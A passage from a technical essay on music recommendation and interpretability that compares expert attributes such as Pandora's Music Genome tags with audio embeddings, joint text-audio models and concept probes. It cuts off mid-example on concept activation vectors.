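The learned distance raised the AUC to 0.808 on songs by artists absent from the training data. McFee and colleagues also took the square root of each fraction, but this made no significant difference without the learning. For a track by the free-jazz saxophonist Ornette Coleman, the ordinary distance returned Judas Priest, Def Leppard and KC & The Sunshine Band as the closest matches. The learned distance returned Wynton Marsalis, Dizzy Gillespie and Michael Brecker, although its top five also included Ramsey Lewis's "Here Comes Santa Claus".

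For the expert description, they used a list of 1,053 Music Genome tags, which is longer than the list Tingle and colleagues describe for the same collection. They compared songs by how much their tags overlapped.

| Description of the song | AUC before learning | AUC with a learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 audio codewords | 0.680 | 0.808 |
| 1,053 expert tags | 0.834 | 0.907 |

The expert tags did better without any learning than the codewords did with it. Learning still improved the results for the expert tags, so the analysts' list was not already weighted the way listeners would weight it. Giving rare tags more weight, a standard technique in text search, lowered the AUC to 0.771.

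The comparison somewhat favoured the human tags, because analysts hear melody, rhythm and form, while the codewords describe only tone colour. The tags also include genre names, which are probably a good guide to who listens to an artist. McFee and colleagues treat the result for human tags as an estimate of the best an audio method could do. That was reasonable for audio methods in 2011, but an audio model might do better by picking up something that listeners care about and no tag describes.

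### Why predicted tags gained less

McFee and colleagues also tested tags predicted from the audio by a program trained on the CAL500 survey. The program turned each song into probabilities over 149 words. Before a distance was learned, these predicted tags beat the codewords. Learning a distance improved both, but the codewords ended up ahead.

This may be because the distance between two songs depends on q − x, the difference between their lists. If the lists are identical, the distance is zero whatever W is. Learning W can change how much a recorded difference counts, but it can't restore a difference that the description has dropped. The tagger reduced every song to 149 numbers before the learning began, so if it gave two styles of metal the same probabilities, no W could separate them. The codewords contain more irrelevant detail, but W can give that detail little weight.

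This is a drawback of putting a vocabulary between the audio and the decision, but it depends on the vocabulary. Learning closed 44% of the gap to a perfect AUC for the human tags and 40% for the codewords. A description in named terms can therefore gain as much from learning as one without names. The predicted tags probably did worse because their list was short and the tagger made mistakes, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

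### Expert attributes as the target

*End-to-end learning for music audio tagging at scale*, by Jordi Pons and colleagues, most of them at Pandora, used the attributes as prediction targets rather than as an alternative to the audio. It compared how well different methods predicted 139 expert annotations from the audio. These annotations included metre, mood, vocal grittiness and subgenres such as hard bop.

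One method fed hand-designed features for timbre, rhythm and harmony to a separate set of decision trees for each annotation. Another was a network designed around musical assumptions. Its input was a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time. It used tall filters that spanned many frequencies to capture timbre, and long filters that spanned more time to capture rhythm. The last was a network with almost no musical assumptions. Its input was the raw waveform and its first filters were only three samples long, so it had to learn from the data which patterns mattered.

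Most of the annotations apply to few songs, so Pons and colleagues preferred PR-AUC to the ordinary AUC. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at each point in a program's ranked list of songs. Precision is the share of the songs picked so far that have the tag, and recall is the share of all the tagged songs found so far. Recall rises further down the list, while precision usually falls. PR-AUC is roughly the average of the precision values measured at each tagged song.

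In the earlier example of 20 tagged songs among 2,000, a program can reach an AUC of 0.95 while ranking 99 untagged songs above all 20 tagged ones. The first tagged song then appears at rank 100, where precision is 1/100, and the last at rank 119, where precision is 20/119. The PR-AUC is only about 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for random guessing.

| Method | Training songs | AUC | PR-AUC | Typical error on graded attributes |
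|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform network | 1 million | 0.925 | 0.612 | 0.147 |
| Musically designed network | 1 million | 0.922 | 0.599 | 0.147 |
| Hand-designed features | 1.2 million | 0.916 | 0.543 | 0.157 |
| Musically designed network | 500,000 | 0.916 | 0.582 | 0.149 |
| Waveform network | 500,000 | 0.912 | 0.564 | 0.150 |
| Waveform network | 100,000 | 0.903 | 0.528 | 0.155 |
| Musically designed network | 100,000 | 0.901 | 0.527 | 0.154 |

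Both networks clearly beat the hand-designed features when trained on a million songs, but scored below them on AUC and PR-AUC when trained on 100,000. The second comparison is uneven because the system with hand-designed features had trained on twelve times as many songs. Even so, the networks trained on 100,000 songs made slightly smaller errors on the graded attributes, such as how acoustic a song is.

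Musical assumptions helped when data was scarcer. With 500,000 songs, the musically designed network beat the waveform network by 0.018 in PR-AUC, but with a million it trailed by 0.013. It also led on the much smaller public collections, by 0.381 to 0.347 on MagnaTagATune and by 0.312 to 0.285 on the Million Song Dataset. A network with these assumptions built in doesn't have to learn that timbre and rhythm matter, but it may also miss patterns that its designer didn't think of. Pons and colleagues tested only one design of each kind at scale, so the amount of data the waveform network needs to overtake the other probably depends on the two designs they chose.

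None of this counts against the expert labels, because the networks learned from the analysts' annotations and the researchers scored them by how closely they reproduced those annotations. The networks also learned something about how the terms relate to one another. The decision trees, which predicted each tag separately, gave high scores to both "East Coast" and "West Coast" for a single rap song, and to both the baroque and classical periods for a Bach aria. The network that Pons and colleagues examined was better at telling such pairs apart.

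Expert labels can also shape a representation that people then use for other tasks. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning of Audio Representations for Music Understanding*, McCallum, Korzeniowski and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of network in two ways on about 1.8 million songs. One version learned to predict 500 expert labels, while the other learned without labels by recognising which three-second snippets came from nearby points in the same track. They then froze the networks and trained probes on 15 data sets covering properties such as genre, mood, instruments, key and pitch.

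Training on the expert labels gave the best results on a wide range of tagging tasks, but the learned representation transferred less well to tasks that the labels did not cover. A network trained to predict a vocabulary apparently keeps more of what the vocabulary names and less of everything else. That probably makes the network easier to describe using that vocabulary. It also means that finding the vocabulary's concepts easily in such a network is only weak evidence that they would fit a model trained another way.

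### Learning from listeners

McFee and colleagues used listening data to reweight a fixed description of the audio. Van den Oord and colleagues (2013), in *Deep content-based music recommendation*, used it to learn the description as well. Collaborative filtering can give each song a vector based on who plays it, but a new song has no plays and so no vector. They trained models to predict the vector from the audio alone. These target vectors contained no expert terms, only patterns in what people played. A network working from spectrograms predicted the vectors better than a model working from summaries of MFCCs. Tamm and Aljanaki (2026), in *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems*, credit the work with making spectrograms the standard way to represent music in recommenders.

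Several researchers have asked listeners to judge recommendations directly. Magno and Sable (2008) had volunteers rate songs without knowing which system had chosen them. The researchers' own programs, which analysed the audio signal, did about as well as the commercial services, which included Pandora, Last.fm and the AllMusic guide. McFee and colleagues cite a survey by Barrington and others in which playlists from Apple's iTunes Genius, which relied at least partly on collaborative filtering, were as good as or better than those based on acoustic content or metadata.

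Studies like these provide little evidence about expert attributes themselves. Jones and Pu (2007) compared Pandora with Last.fm, but the two services differed in their catalogues and interfaces as well as in how they chose songs. A listener might prefer Pandora because it is easier to start a station there. An experiment that isolated the attributes would keep the catalogue, interface and selection method fixed and change only the description of the songs. The experiment by McFee and colleagues comes closer to this, although it measures shared audiences rather than listeners' judgments of whether the results sound right.

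### Newer audio models

The audio models in all these comparisons are now old. In *Benchmarking Music Autotagging with MGPHot Expert Annotations vs. Generic Tag Datasets*, Ramoneda and colleagues tested newer models on MGPHot's expert attributes and on two collections of generic tags. They divided each attribute into low, moderate and high, which gave 174 tags. The scores below are mean average precision, which is close to PR-AUC averaged over tags. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

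| Model | What it learned from | MagnaTagATune | MTG-Jamendo | MGPHot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEST | genre labels from Discogs | 0.493 | 0.154 | 0.347 |
| OMAR-RQ | masked stretches of audio | 0.484 | 0.135 | 0.365 |
| MusicFM | masked stretches of audio | 0.444 | 0.122 | 0.358 |
| CLAP | audio paired with text | 0.443 | 0.124 | 0.375 |
| MERT | masked stretches of audio | 0.442 | 0.139 | 0.365 |
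| Whisper | transcribed speech | 0.376 | 0.099 | 0.365 |

Of the six models, MAEST ranks first on both generic collections and last on the expert attributes, so a researcher who chose a model by its score on generic tags would have chosen the worst one for finding expert attributes. Ramoneda and colleagues attribute MAEST's rankings to its training on genres, which make up nearly half the tags in MTG-Jamendo and matter less in MGPHot. But the differences on MGPHot are small, and averaging each model's vectors over a track may hide attributes that depend on how a song develops.

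Attributes about lyrics were the hardest to predict, and "Major/Minor" was also especially hard. The latter is surprising because musicians agree fairly well on whether a single chord is major or minor. Evidently, a term that people apply consistently can still be hard to predict from an embedding.

Tamm and Aljanaki measured how well embeddings from nine pretrained models worked in a recommender, with MFCCs as a baseline. They trained recommenders on a year of listening records and tested them on the following month. The score was the share of users who went on to play at least one of their 50 recommended songs.

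Recommending the songs whose embeddings were closest to a user's past listening scored between 1.5% and 3.7%. When the recommenders could also learn from listening records, the best combination scored 47%. It used embeddings from MusiCNN, an older network trained to predict 50 Last.fm tags. The same recommender scored 43% without any audio information, and a different one that used only listening records scored 56%. Listening records seem to be more useful for recommending songs that people have already played than any of these descriptions of how the songs sound.

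Audio mattered more for the 589 songs that first appeared in the test month. With lists of 20 songs, embeddings from Jukebox, OpenAI's music-generation model, gave the best result, 68%. On familiar songs, Jukebox's best score was lower than that of any other model. MusiCNN reached only 57% on new songs, about the same as the MFCCs.

Models that were good at tagging were therefore not reliably good at recommendation. MusiCNN also shows how narrow a representation trained on tags can be. Its developers' figures show that it identified the key of a piece correctly 13% of the time, compared with 67% for MusicFM. Tamm and Aljanaki used a single collection, and many of their results are too close to rank with confidence, especially for new songs. They also did not test expert attributes, so we can't tell from their work whether the human tags that performed best in 2011 would still do so.

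### What Pandora uses now

Pandora still says that the Music Genome Project "powers" its service. On an older version of its page, the company also said it did not use machine listening. Relying only on analysts limited the catalogue. The project had covered fewer than two million songs by about 2017, when other services advertised more than 30 million, according to The Outline's *The Music Genome Project isn’t done*. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Machine Learning Is Reinventing the Way We Discover Music*, a Pandora employee described a machine-learning algorithm that combined listeners' preferences with information about the songs, including the attributes assigned by analysts.

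Staff at Pandora's owner, SiriusXM, give a more detailed account in *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (Mei, Henkel and colleagues, 2025). They describe a network that reads up to 400 of a listener's thumbs up and thumbs down and ranks songs for a station. It represents each track as the sum of learned vectors for the song, its artist and its genre. The researchers replaced each song's separate vector with a short code, designed so that similar songs would share parts of their codes. They made the codes from an audio embedding and metadata such as genre and release year. The new version halved the number of values the network had to learn. In a 30-day trial with ten million listeners, it increased the variety of songs and left the main business measures unchanged.

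Mei and colleagues do not list expert attributes among the inputs. The attributes may still have an indirect influence, because for the audio embedding they cite McCallum and colleagues, who trained some of their networks on expert labels. Attributes may also be used in other parts of the service, such as choosing which songs to rank. According to an article on Pandora's site, the company's machine-learning staff use the analysts' ratings. On this evidence, the attributes have probably gone from being the main basis for choosing songs to being one source of data among several.

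### Retrieval scores and inspection

Mei and colleagues also tried giving songs random codes. When the network had no vectors for artist and genre, codes based on content did better than random ones. When it had those vectors, the random codes worked just as well, and the ranking was still about 10% more accurate than with artist and genre alone. A random code contributes to good recommendations, but an inspector can learn nothing from it because no part of it corresponds to anything in the music.

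In 2011, McFee and colleagues replaced audio codewords with expert tags and got an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.808 for the codewords. This shows that songs with similar tags tend to share an audience. The tags have meanings, but the result doesn't establish that they can explain how another model, such as the codeword system, ranks songs. To test that, an inspector would have to use the tags to predict the codeword system's rankings, including its mistakes.

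Improving retrieval can also make a vocabulary harder to interpret. Before learning a distance for the human tags, McFee and colleagues compressed the tag lists into a smaller set of dimensions, so the system that reached 0.907 compared songs on mixtures of many tags. One could trace each mixture back to its tags, but songs no longer had a separate value for "tenor saxophone".

Listening data also reflects fame, age and marketing. Westergren called the Music Genome Project "completely popularity-blind", and an attribute list designed that way will score worse against listening data whenever two artists share an audience because both are famous. That isn't a flaw in a list meant to describe sound, but it can mislead someone inspecting a recommender that relies heavily on popularity. If the inspector's vocabulary contains only musical terms, she can find a shared tempo or a similar voice for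 almost any pair of famous songs, and she will report a musical reason for a recommendation the system made because the songs were popular.

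## How much does a fixed vocabulary leave out?

Information theory puts an exact limit on what a list with a missing term, such as popularity, can tell an inspector. Let Z be a model's representation of a song, C the concept scores that probes compute from Z, and Y the target, which could be a genre or the model's own decision. The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the *data processing inequality*,

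I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

The probes have only Z to work from, and processing Z can lose information about Y but cannot add any.

Suppose jazz, blues, rock and country are equally common and Z identifies the genre, Y, exactly. Z then gives two bits of information about Y. If C is a single yes-or-no score that separates jazz and blues from rock and country, it gives only one bit, and no processing of C can tell jazz from blues. The other bit is I(Y; Z | C), the information Z gives about Y once C is known. A program that reduces songs to 149 words before comparing them can lose information in the same way.

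Bits are hard to measure in a real network, so researchers usually compare performance:

coverage loss = performance from Z − performance from C

residual gain = performance from C and Z together − performance from C

The residual test checks whether the full representation still helps once the concepts are available. With a perfect classifier, the two figures would be equal, because C contains nothing that isn't in Z. For a real classifier, information that is explicit in C may be easier to use than the same information in Z, so adding C to Z can improve the result without adding information. The concept scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem called leakage. When this happens, a small coverage loss overstates how much the terms themselves cover.

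The inequality doesn't limit ratings that people make by listening, because an analyst starts from the recording and may hear something that is missing from Z.

### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned coverage loss into a score for concepts inside a network. They cut the network at an intermediate layer and treat each concept as a direction in that layer's activations. An input scores highly on a concept if its activations point that way, and low scores count as zero. A small second network then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from the rebuilt activations. The completeness score is

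η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to reach the network's usual accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

For a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50%, the concepts alone gave about 89% accuracy. The setup made a high score easier to reach, because the task has only two answers and every ten-word stretch of a review gets its own four scores, so a long review has hundreds of them. An algorithm also chose the four concepts to make completeness high, an advantage that a list written by people in advance would not have. People then had to guess what the concepts meant from typical phrases.

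Yeh and colleagues compare both predictions with the reviews' true labels, not with each other. Two classifiers that are 90% and 89% accurate could disagree on up to 21% of reviews if they made mistakes on different ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) comes closer to comparing the two directly, by treating completeness as a measure of how well the model's own output can be inferred from the concepts.

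The number of terms in a vocabulary is a poor guide to its completeness. Suppose a model recommends a song when it is live or acoustic, but not both, and each is true of half the songs independently. A vocabulary with "live" but not "acoustic" contains half the relevant concepts, but its completeness is 0, because knowing whether a song is live leaves the decision at 50-50. Yeh and colleagues show that, for a rule of this kind with any number of concepts, leaving out just one reduces completeness to 0.

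### Forty-eight attributes and 59 genres

Prockup and colleagues compared their 48 attributes with 832 numbers computed from the audio as inputs for identifying 12 broad genres and 47 subgenres. Of the 832 numbers, 460 summarise timbre and 372 summarise rhythm. No artist appeared in both the training and test songs. The table gives the AUC for four kinds of input.

| Input to the genre model | Mean | Disco | Reggae | Country | Acid jazz |
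|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attribute ratings | 0.931 | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.955 | 0.891 |
| Audio features | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.841 |
| Attributes predicted from audio | 0.897 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.763 |
| Predicted attributes plus audio | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

Replacing the 832 features with 48 predicted attributes lowered the score by only 0.008 on average. Adding the features back raised it by 0.018, so the combination scored higher than the features alone. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a logistic regression leaves some of the information in the features unused. With the attribute models in between, the system resembles a small neural network whose middle layer was trained on the analysts' ratings.

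Prediction error caused more of the loss than the short list of terms did. The human and predicted ratings use the same 48 terms, so the fall from 0.931 with human ratings to 0.897 with predicted ones is due to prediction error. The models estimated some attributes well from the audio, such as swing, with an AUC of 0.90, but they explained only 27% of the variation on average in the graded timbre attributes, which include vocal grittiness.

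Results for individual genres help separate prediction error from gaps in the vocabulary. For disco, the human ratings did worse than the audio features. People supplied these ratings, so prediction error can't be the reason. The features probably contain something about disco that none of the 48 terms expresses. The same pattern appears for reggae and, more weakly, for rap.

Country is the reverse case. The coverage loss was 0.005, so the predicted attributes kept nearly everything in the audio features, but the features lacked much of what the analysts heard. An inspector who had only the features would miss this gap. A small coverage loss can therefore mean that the vocabulary is rich or that the representation is poor.

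For acid jazz, the predicted attributes scored 0.078 below the audio, but human ratings on the same terms scored 0.050 above it. So better attribute models would help more here than a longer vocabulary.

The evidence on disco isn't conclusive. A model that adds up 832 inputs is more flexible than one that adds up 48, which may account for part of the gap. The 48 terms are also only a fraction of the hundreds Pandora uses, and whatever identifies disco may be among the terms that Prockup and colleagues left out, such as those for harmony.

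The study also favours the human ratings because Pandora's experts supplied both the attributes and the genre labels. An analyst who recognises bebop may expect swing and rate it higher. Prockup and colleagues never combined the human ratings with the audio features, which would have been the most direct test of what the list leaves out. The score of 0.955 for country shows that the terms hold a lot of information about that genre, but the audio might still have added to it.

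### Other musical traditions

The human attributes did least well on world subgenres, a group that ranges from Cajun to Indian music, although their AUC of 0.904 is still high. Distinguishing Indian music from everything else is easier than describing a piece of it in the terms its musicians use. *From West to East* (Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos, 2023) lists the most frequent tags in collections from several traditions.

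| Collection | Music | Five most frequent tags |
|---|---|---|
| MagnaTagATune | mainly Western | guitar, classical, slow, techno, strings |
| Lyra | Greek folk | voice, traditional, violin, percussion, laouto |
| Turkish-makam | Turkish | voice, kanun, tanbur, ney, orchestra |
| Hindustani | North Indian | voice, tabla, khayal, harmonium, teentaal |
| Carnatic | South Indian | voice, violin, mridangam, kriti, adi |

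Of MagnaTagATune's ten most frequent tags, only "guitar" is also in the top ten of any of the other four datasets. This exaggerates the difference, because players of a game chose MagnaTagATune's tags, while the Turkish and Indian ones come from catalogue entries. But many of the missing terms are basic to the music they describe. Knowing that a piece is slow and has strings won't identify its raga (melodic framework), tala (rhythmic cycle) or makam (Turkish melodic mode).

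Papaioannou and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on one tradition's tags could predict another's. They took a network trained on MagnaTagATune and retrained only its output layer on the Turkish tags. Its AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.870 for the same kind of network trained on the Turkish collection from the start. A network trained on Turkish tags and adapted in the same way reached 0.852 on MagnaTagATune, compared with 0.912 for one trained on MagnaTagATune from the start. When they retrained every layer, both gaps almost disappeared. The narrowing that McCallum and colleagues found with expert labels therefore seems to occur between traditions too, whether the network was first trained on Western or Turkish tags.

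Larger models trained on more varied audio have partly closed the gap. *Universal Music Representations?* (Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos, 2025) tested five of them with trained probes. The best, Qwen2-Audio, had an AUC of 0.966 on a Western genre collection and 0.822 on the Carnatic one. The older and much smaller network from the 2023 study had an AUC of 0.739 on the same Carnatic tags. The 2025 paper presents such declines from Western to non-Western music as a sign of Western bias, but ragas may just be harder to identify than genres.

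*CultureMERT* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, which is to train a model further on 650 hours of Turkish, Indian and Greek music. The resulting model uses one representation for several traditions, but its evaluation still uses a different tag list for each collection.

### Rare terms and new styles

Averages over a vocabulary can hide poor results on its rare terms. In the 2025 study, Papaioannou and colleagues extended each tag list with less common tags and gave the models three examples of each. After adaptation to each collection, Qwen2-Audio's F-measure was 0.57 when every tagging decision counted equally, which gives common tags more weight, and 0.32 when every tag counted equally. For Carnatic music the figures were 0.63 and 0.20.

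This test also gives better evidence of Western bias, because the small older network had to predict the same tags. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.40 on the Western genre collection, compared with 0.29 for the small network. On the Turkish collection, the small network scored 0.30 and the best large model 0.29. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the small network had already learned the common tags of each collection.

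A fixed list also can't contain terms for music that didn't exist when the list was written. In *MGP2*, a post on Pandora's forum, CamiloPandora describes the company's complete redesign of its original scheme, with new taxonomies and text-based tags intended to make annotation more accurate and complete. When a term is added, none of the songs already analysed has a rating for it. CamiloPandora reports in *The Future of the Music Genome Project®* that there are over 2.2 million of these songs. Even at one minute per song, rating them all on a single new attribute would take almost 37,000 hours.

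In *Extending Music Annotation Schemas*, Plachouras, Benetos and Pauwels (2026) measured how many new ratings a model needs before it can fill in the rest. They hid seven of MGPHot's 58 attributes, then revealed the ratings of those attributes for 8, 32 or 128 songs and predicted the ratings for the test songs. The hidden attributes were either the seven that describe vocals or one from each of the seven categories.

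The most reliable method tested was to freeze an existing audio model and fit a linear predictor for each new attribute. With ratings for 128 songs, its error was close to that of a network trained on ratings for the full training set of 12,800. Retraining more of the network made little difference, and made results somewhat worse when only eight songs had ratings. A hundred or so careful ratings may therefore be enough to build a usable probe for a missing concept, provided that the person inspecting the model has thought of the concept and the model's representation already contains it.

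### Replacing the list with free text

Joint text-audio embeddings are an attempt to do without the list. The best-known are Google's MuLan and several models called CLAP, short for contrastive language-audio pretraining. One network turns a recording into a vector, and another turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training brings each recording close to its own description and pushes it away from the descriptions of other recordings in the same batch. For recording i, a typical loss is

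loss = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between recording i and text j, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. If a recording has a similarity of 0.6 to its own text and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others, and τ is 0.1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.98 and the loss is nearly zero.

After training, any phrase can serve as a concept, without annotators or a fixed list. To find gritty vocals, an inspector types "gritty vocals" and ranks the songs by how close they are to that text. If she wants a rating, she can write descriptions for points on a scale, as Plachouras and colleagues did. For tempo, they wrote five descriptions, from "very slow" at 0 to "very fast" at 1, and rated each song by averaging the five values, with more weight on the descriptions closest to the song.

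On the hidden attributes, these ratings from CLAP and Music Flamingo, a model that answers written questions about audio, had larger errors than guessing the average of the few revealed ratings for every song. Some of CLAP's error could have come from its similarities being on the wrong scale, so Plachouras and colleagues used the revealed ratings to rescale them. The rescaled similarities had only a limited advantage over guessing the average, especially for vocals. Linear predictors that used CLAP's audio vectors directly did better with any number of rated songs. The audio vectors evidently contained information about the attributes that CLAP's similarities between audio and text did not capture.

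A fixed vocabulary can also limit models that accept free text, through the captions used to train them. According to Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2026), in *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music*, programs generate most music captions from tag collections. A model trained on such captions accepts any phrase but may have learned little beyond the original tags. An inspector can see that a term is missing from an expert list, but a joint embedding returns a similarity for every phrase, including phrases it has learned nothing about.

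Newer models change the text they learn from or the way they are trained. *AllMusicCaps* (2026) presents about 245,000 captions drawn from album reviews and other album information, which probably give a model a wider vocabulary than tags do. A CLAP model trained partly on these captions scored highest on text-to-music search and most classification tests, but not on a test of instrument identification. *SLAP* (2025) reports better search and classification from a training method that needs no mismatched pairs. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) makes the audio vector depend on a written prompt, so a user can compare recordings on a chosen attribute.

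### Words that joint embeddings handle badly

Timbre adjectives are one weak point. Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025), in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, used 34 musically trained listeners' ratings of how well 16 words, such as "bright" and "raspy", fitted 61 instruments. For each word, they correlated the average ratings with a model's similarity scores for the word and each instrument. The average correlation was 0.117 for LAION-CLAP, the best of four models, and −0.011 for MuQ-MuLan, which was trained specifically on music.

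The same models did better when the sound changed but the instrument stayed the same. Deng and colleagues took audio effects that people had associated with particular words, applied them to three recordings at increasing strength, and checked whether each recording moved towards the word. With MuQ-MuLan, the recording moved towards the word in 78% of cases, but all three recordings did so for only 48% of the words. Words for echo and space, such as "church" and "haunting", were among the most reliable. The models may represent large changes in reverberation much better than subtler differences, such as those between a warm clarinet and a bright one.

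*Negation* is a more serious weakness. Vasilakis and colleagues trained a CLAP model on the Million Song Dataset and had it choose between a song's caption and a version with its tags negated, such as "no guitar" for a song with a guitar. The model did no better than chance. Tag collections rarely record what is absent, so it had seen very few examples of "no" or "without". Adding negated captions to the training and penalising the model for placing them near the originals made it almost always prefer the original. But it had only partly learned what negation means. When one caption negated half the tags and the other negated all of them, the best versions of the model chose the half-negated one only about 60% of the time.

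*The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) tested eight models on everyday sounds, using four-option questions whose correct answer stated that some sound was absent. On one collection, the models chose that answer between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The models treat any sound named in the text as present, so a true statement such as "no human speech" makes them less likely to choose the correct answer. In their controlled test with CLAP models, asking for recordings without a sound still favoured recordings that had it, about a quarter as strongly as asking for the sound did.

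Joint embeddings also fail to capture which word describes which instrument. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) wrote captions for 400 two-instrument recordings, then swapped one property between the instruments, so that "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". Four models scored the correct caption higher between 43% and 52% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The text vectors are at least partly at fault, because the swap changed a caption's vector less than rewording it with synonyms did, even though only the swap changes the meaning.

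Cheng and Lerch suggest, without testing it, that the training method is responsible. To match a recording with its caption, a model only has to distinguish that caption from those of other recordings, and it can usually do so from which words appear, regardless of how they are combined. An expert list avoids the problem because its terms already join the property to the instrument. MGPHot, for example, has a single attribute for electric guitar distortion, and a rating of 0 means there is none.

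Models that answer questions about audio seem to do better on swapped captions, but part of their success comes from guessing. Qwen2-Audio was right 68% of the time with the recordings and 64% of the time without them, because it could guess from the fact that distorted guitars are more common than distorted pianos. Cheng and Lerch built 300 pairs of recordings that differed only in which instrument entered first, so that each caption was right for one recording and wrong for the other. All five models scored between 50% and 54%. An inspector who relied on such a model's descriptions could learn what is typical of music rather than what is in the recording.

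A model can score well on ordinary search and still have these weaknesses. WAVE ranked the right recording first more often than any other model in Kuan and Lee's standard search test on the same collection, but it got 0.9% of the negation questions right.

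## Does a model use the concepts that can be read from it?

Even a vocabulary with no gaps can be unfaithful to how a model decides. Suppose a probe predicts from a recommender's embedding whether a song has a tenor saxophone, and is right for 95% of songs. An inspector might take this as support for any of these claims:

- *The concept is predictable.* Something in the activations goes along with tenor saxophones closely enough for a classifier to find it.
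- *The concept has its own direction.* Moving the activations along one line adds saxophone and changes little else.
- *The model uses the concept.* Changing the part of the activations that represents the saxophone would change the recommendations.

The 95% result shows only that the concept can be predicted from the activations. Suppose songs with a saxophone have the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and songs without one have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A small neural network can learn that matching signs mean a saxophone, but no straight line separates the two groups, so no single direction represents the concept. Even if a concept does have a direction, the next layer may multiply it by zero and so not use it.

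Some concepts have a shape that a single direction can't capture. Note names repeat every octave, so the twelve of them form a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) looks for this kind of shape in music models, after researchers found that language models represent days and months as circles.

### Probes and their controls

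A linear probe computes a score for each possible label c,

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the activation vector, and predicts the label with the highest score. The researcher fits the weights w and the constants b. Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Layer?*, warn that a high score can reflect the probe's own capacity as well as what the model represents. Several controls help to separate the two.

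*Random labels* test how much a probe can learn by itself. A researcher could toss a coin for each artist, label all of that artist's songs heads or tails, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new songs by the same artists, it is recognising artists, and it may be doing the same when it seems to detect gritty vocals.

*An untrained model* with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of the probe's score comes from the input. Random weights scramble a sound but preserve some of its information, so a probe can often still extract something. Peng and Nuchged ran this control on four models that answer questions about speech in *Represented but Ignored* (2026). On one collection of recordings, a probe on Phi-4's audio encoder identified which of four emotions a speaker was expressing up to 52% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, but a probe on the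 same encoder with random weights did better than 52%.

*Simple baselines* show whether a probe can detect a concept without the model. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) probed two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen, for seven concepts from Western music theory. They synthesised clips in which one concept varies at a time, so that a probe can't identify a chord from the instrument that usually plays it. The chord clips cover every combination of 12 roots, four chord types, three inversions and 92 instruments. As a baseline, they trained probes on hand-designed features. The scores below are accuracies, except for tempo, which is scored by the share of variation that the probe explains. The average covers all seven concepts.

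| Source of the features | Notes | Chord type | Chord progression | Tempo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| MusicGen, small | 0.897 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen, medium | 0.851 | 0.989 | 0.870 | 0.956 | 0.914 |
| MusicGen, large | 0.866 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| Hand-designed features | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.868 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

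Hand-designed features, which involve no learning, identify chord types as accurately as probes on MusicGen do (99%), so that accuracy is not good evidence that MusicGen has learned harmony. On average, the features also beat the two larger versions of MusicGen. The best evidence of learning is Jukebox's lead on chord progressions, which unfold over time. Wei and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder tests. They did not try random labels or untrained models. Their probes on the generators also had a hidden layer, so the scores don't show that any concept corresponds to a direction in a model's representations.

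A low score is also inconclusive, because the probe may have been applied to the wrong layer. Kanatas and colleagues tested 12 music models on 15 tasks. In models trained to fill in masked audio, probes for pitch and harmony did best about 30% of the way through the network, probes for genre and mood about halfway, and probes for rhythm at about 64%. Someone who probes only the final layer could conclude that a model doesn't represent harmony, even though an earlier layer represents it well.

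### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector turns a probe into a statement about the model's output. Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025), in *Beyond Genre*, summarise the original method, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018:

1. Collect recordings that have the concept and recordings that lack it, and save the model's activations for each at one layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups.
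3. Take the normal v to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the recordings that have the concept. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each test recording, compute the derivative of the output along v, which is how fast the output rises as the activations move a small step towards the concept.
5. Report the share of test recordings for which the derivative is positive.

If f is the output, such as the score for "pop", and hᵢ is the activation vector for test recording i, the reported figure is

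share = (number of recordings with ∇f(hᵢ) · v > 0) / (number of recordings)

The weak point is that v depends on the examples. Suppose a layer has two numbers per song. The first is 1 if the singer is a woman and 0 if the singer is a man, and the second is 1 for pop and 0 for anything else. An inspector collects 100 songs:

| | Pop | Not pop |
|---|---|---|
| Female singer | 45 | 5 |
| Male singer | 5 | 45 |

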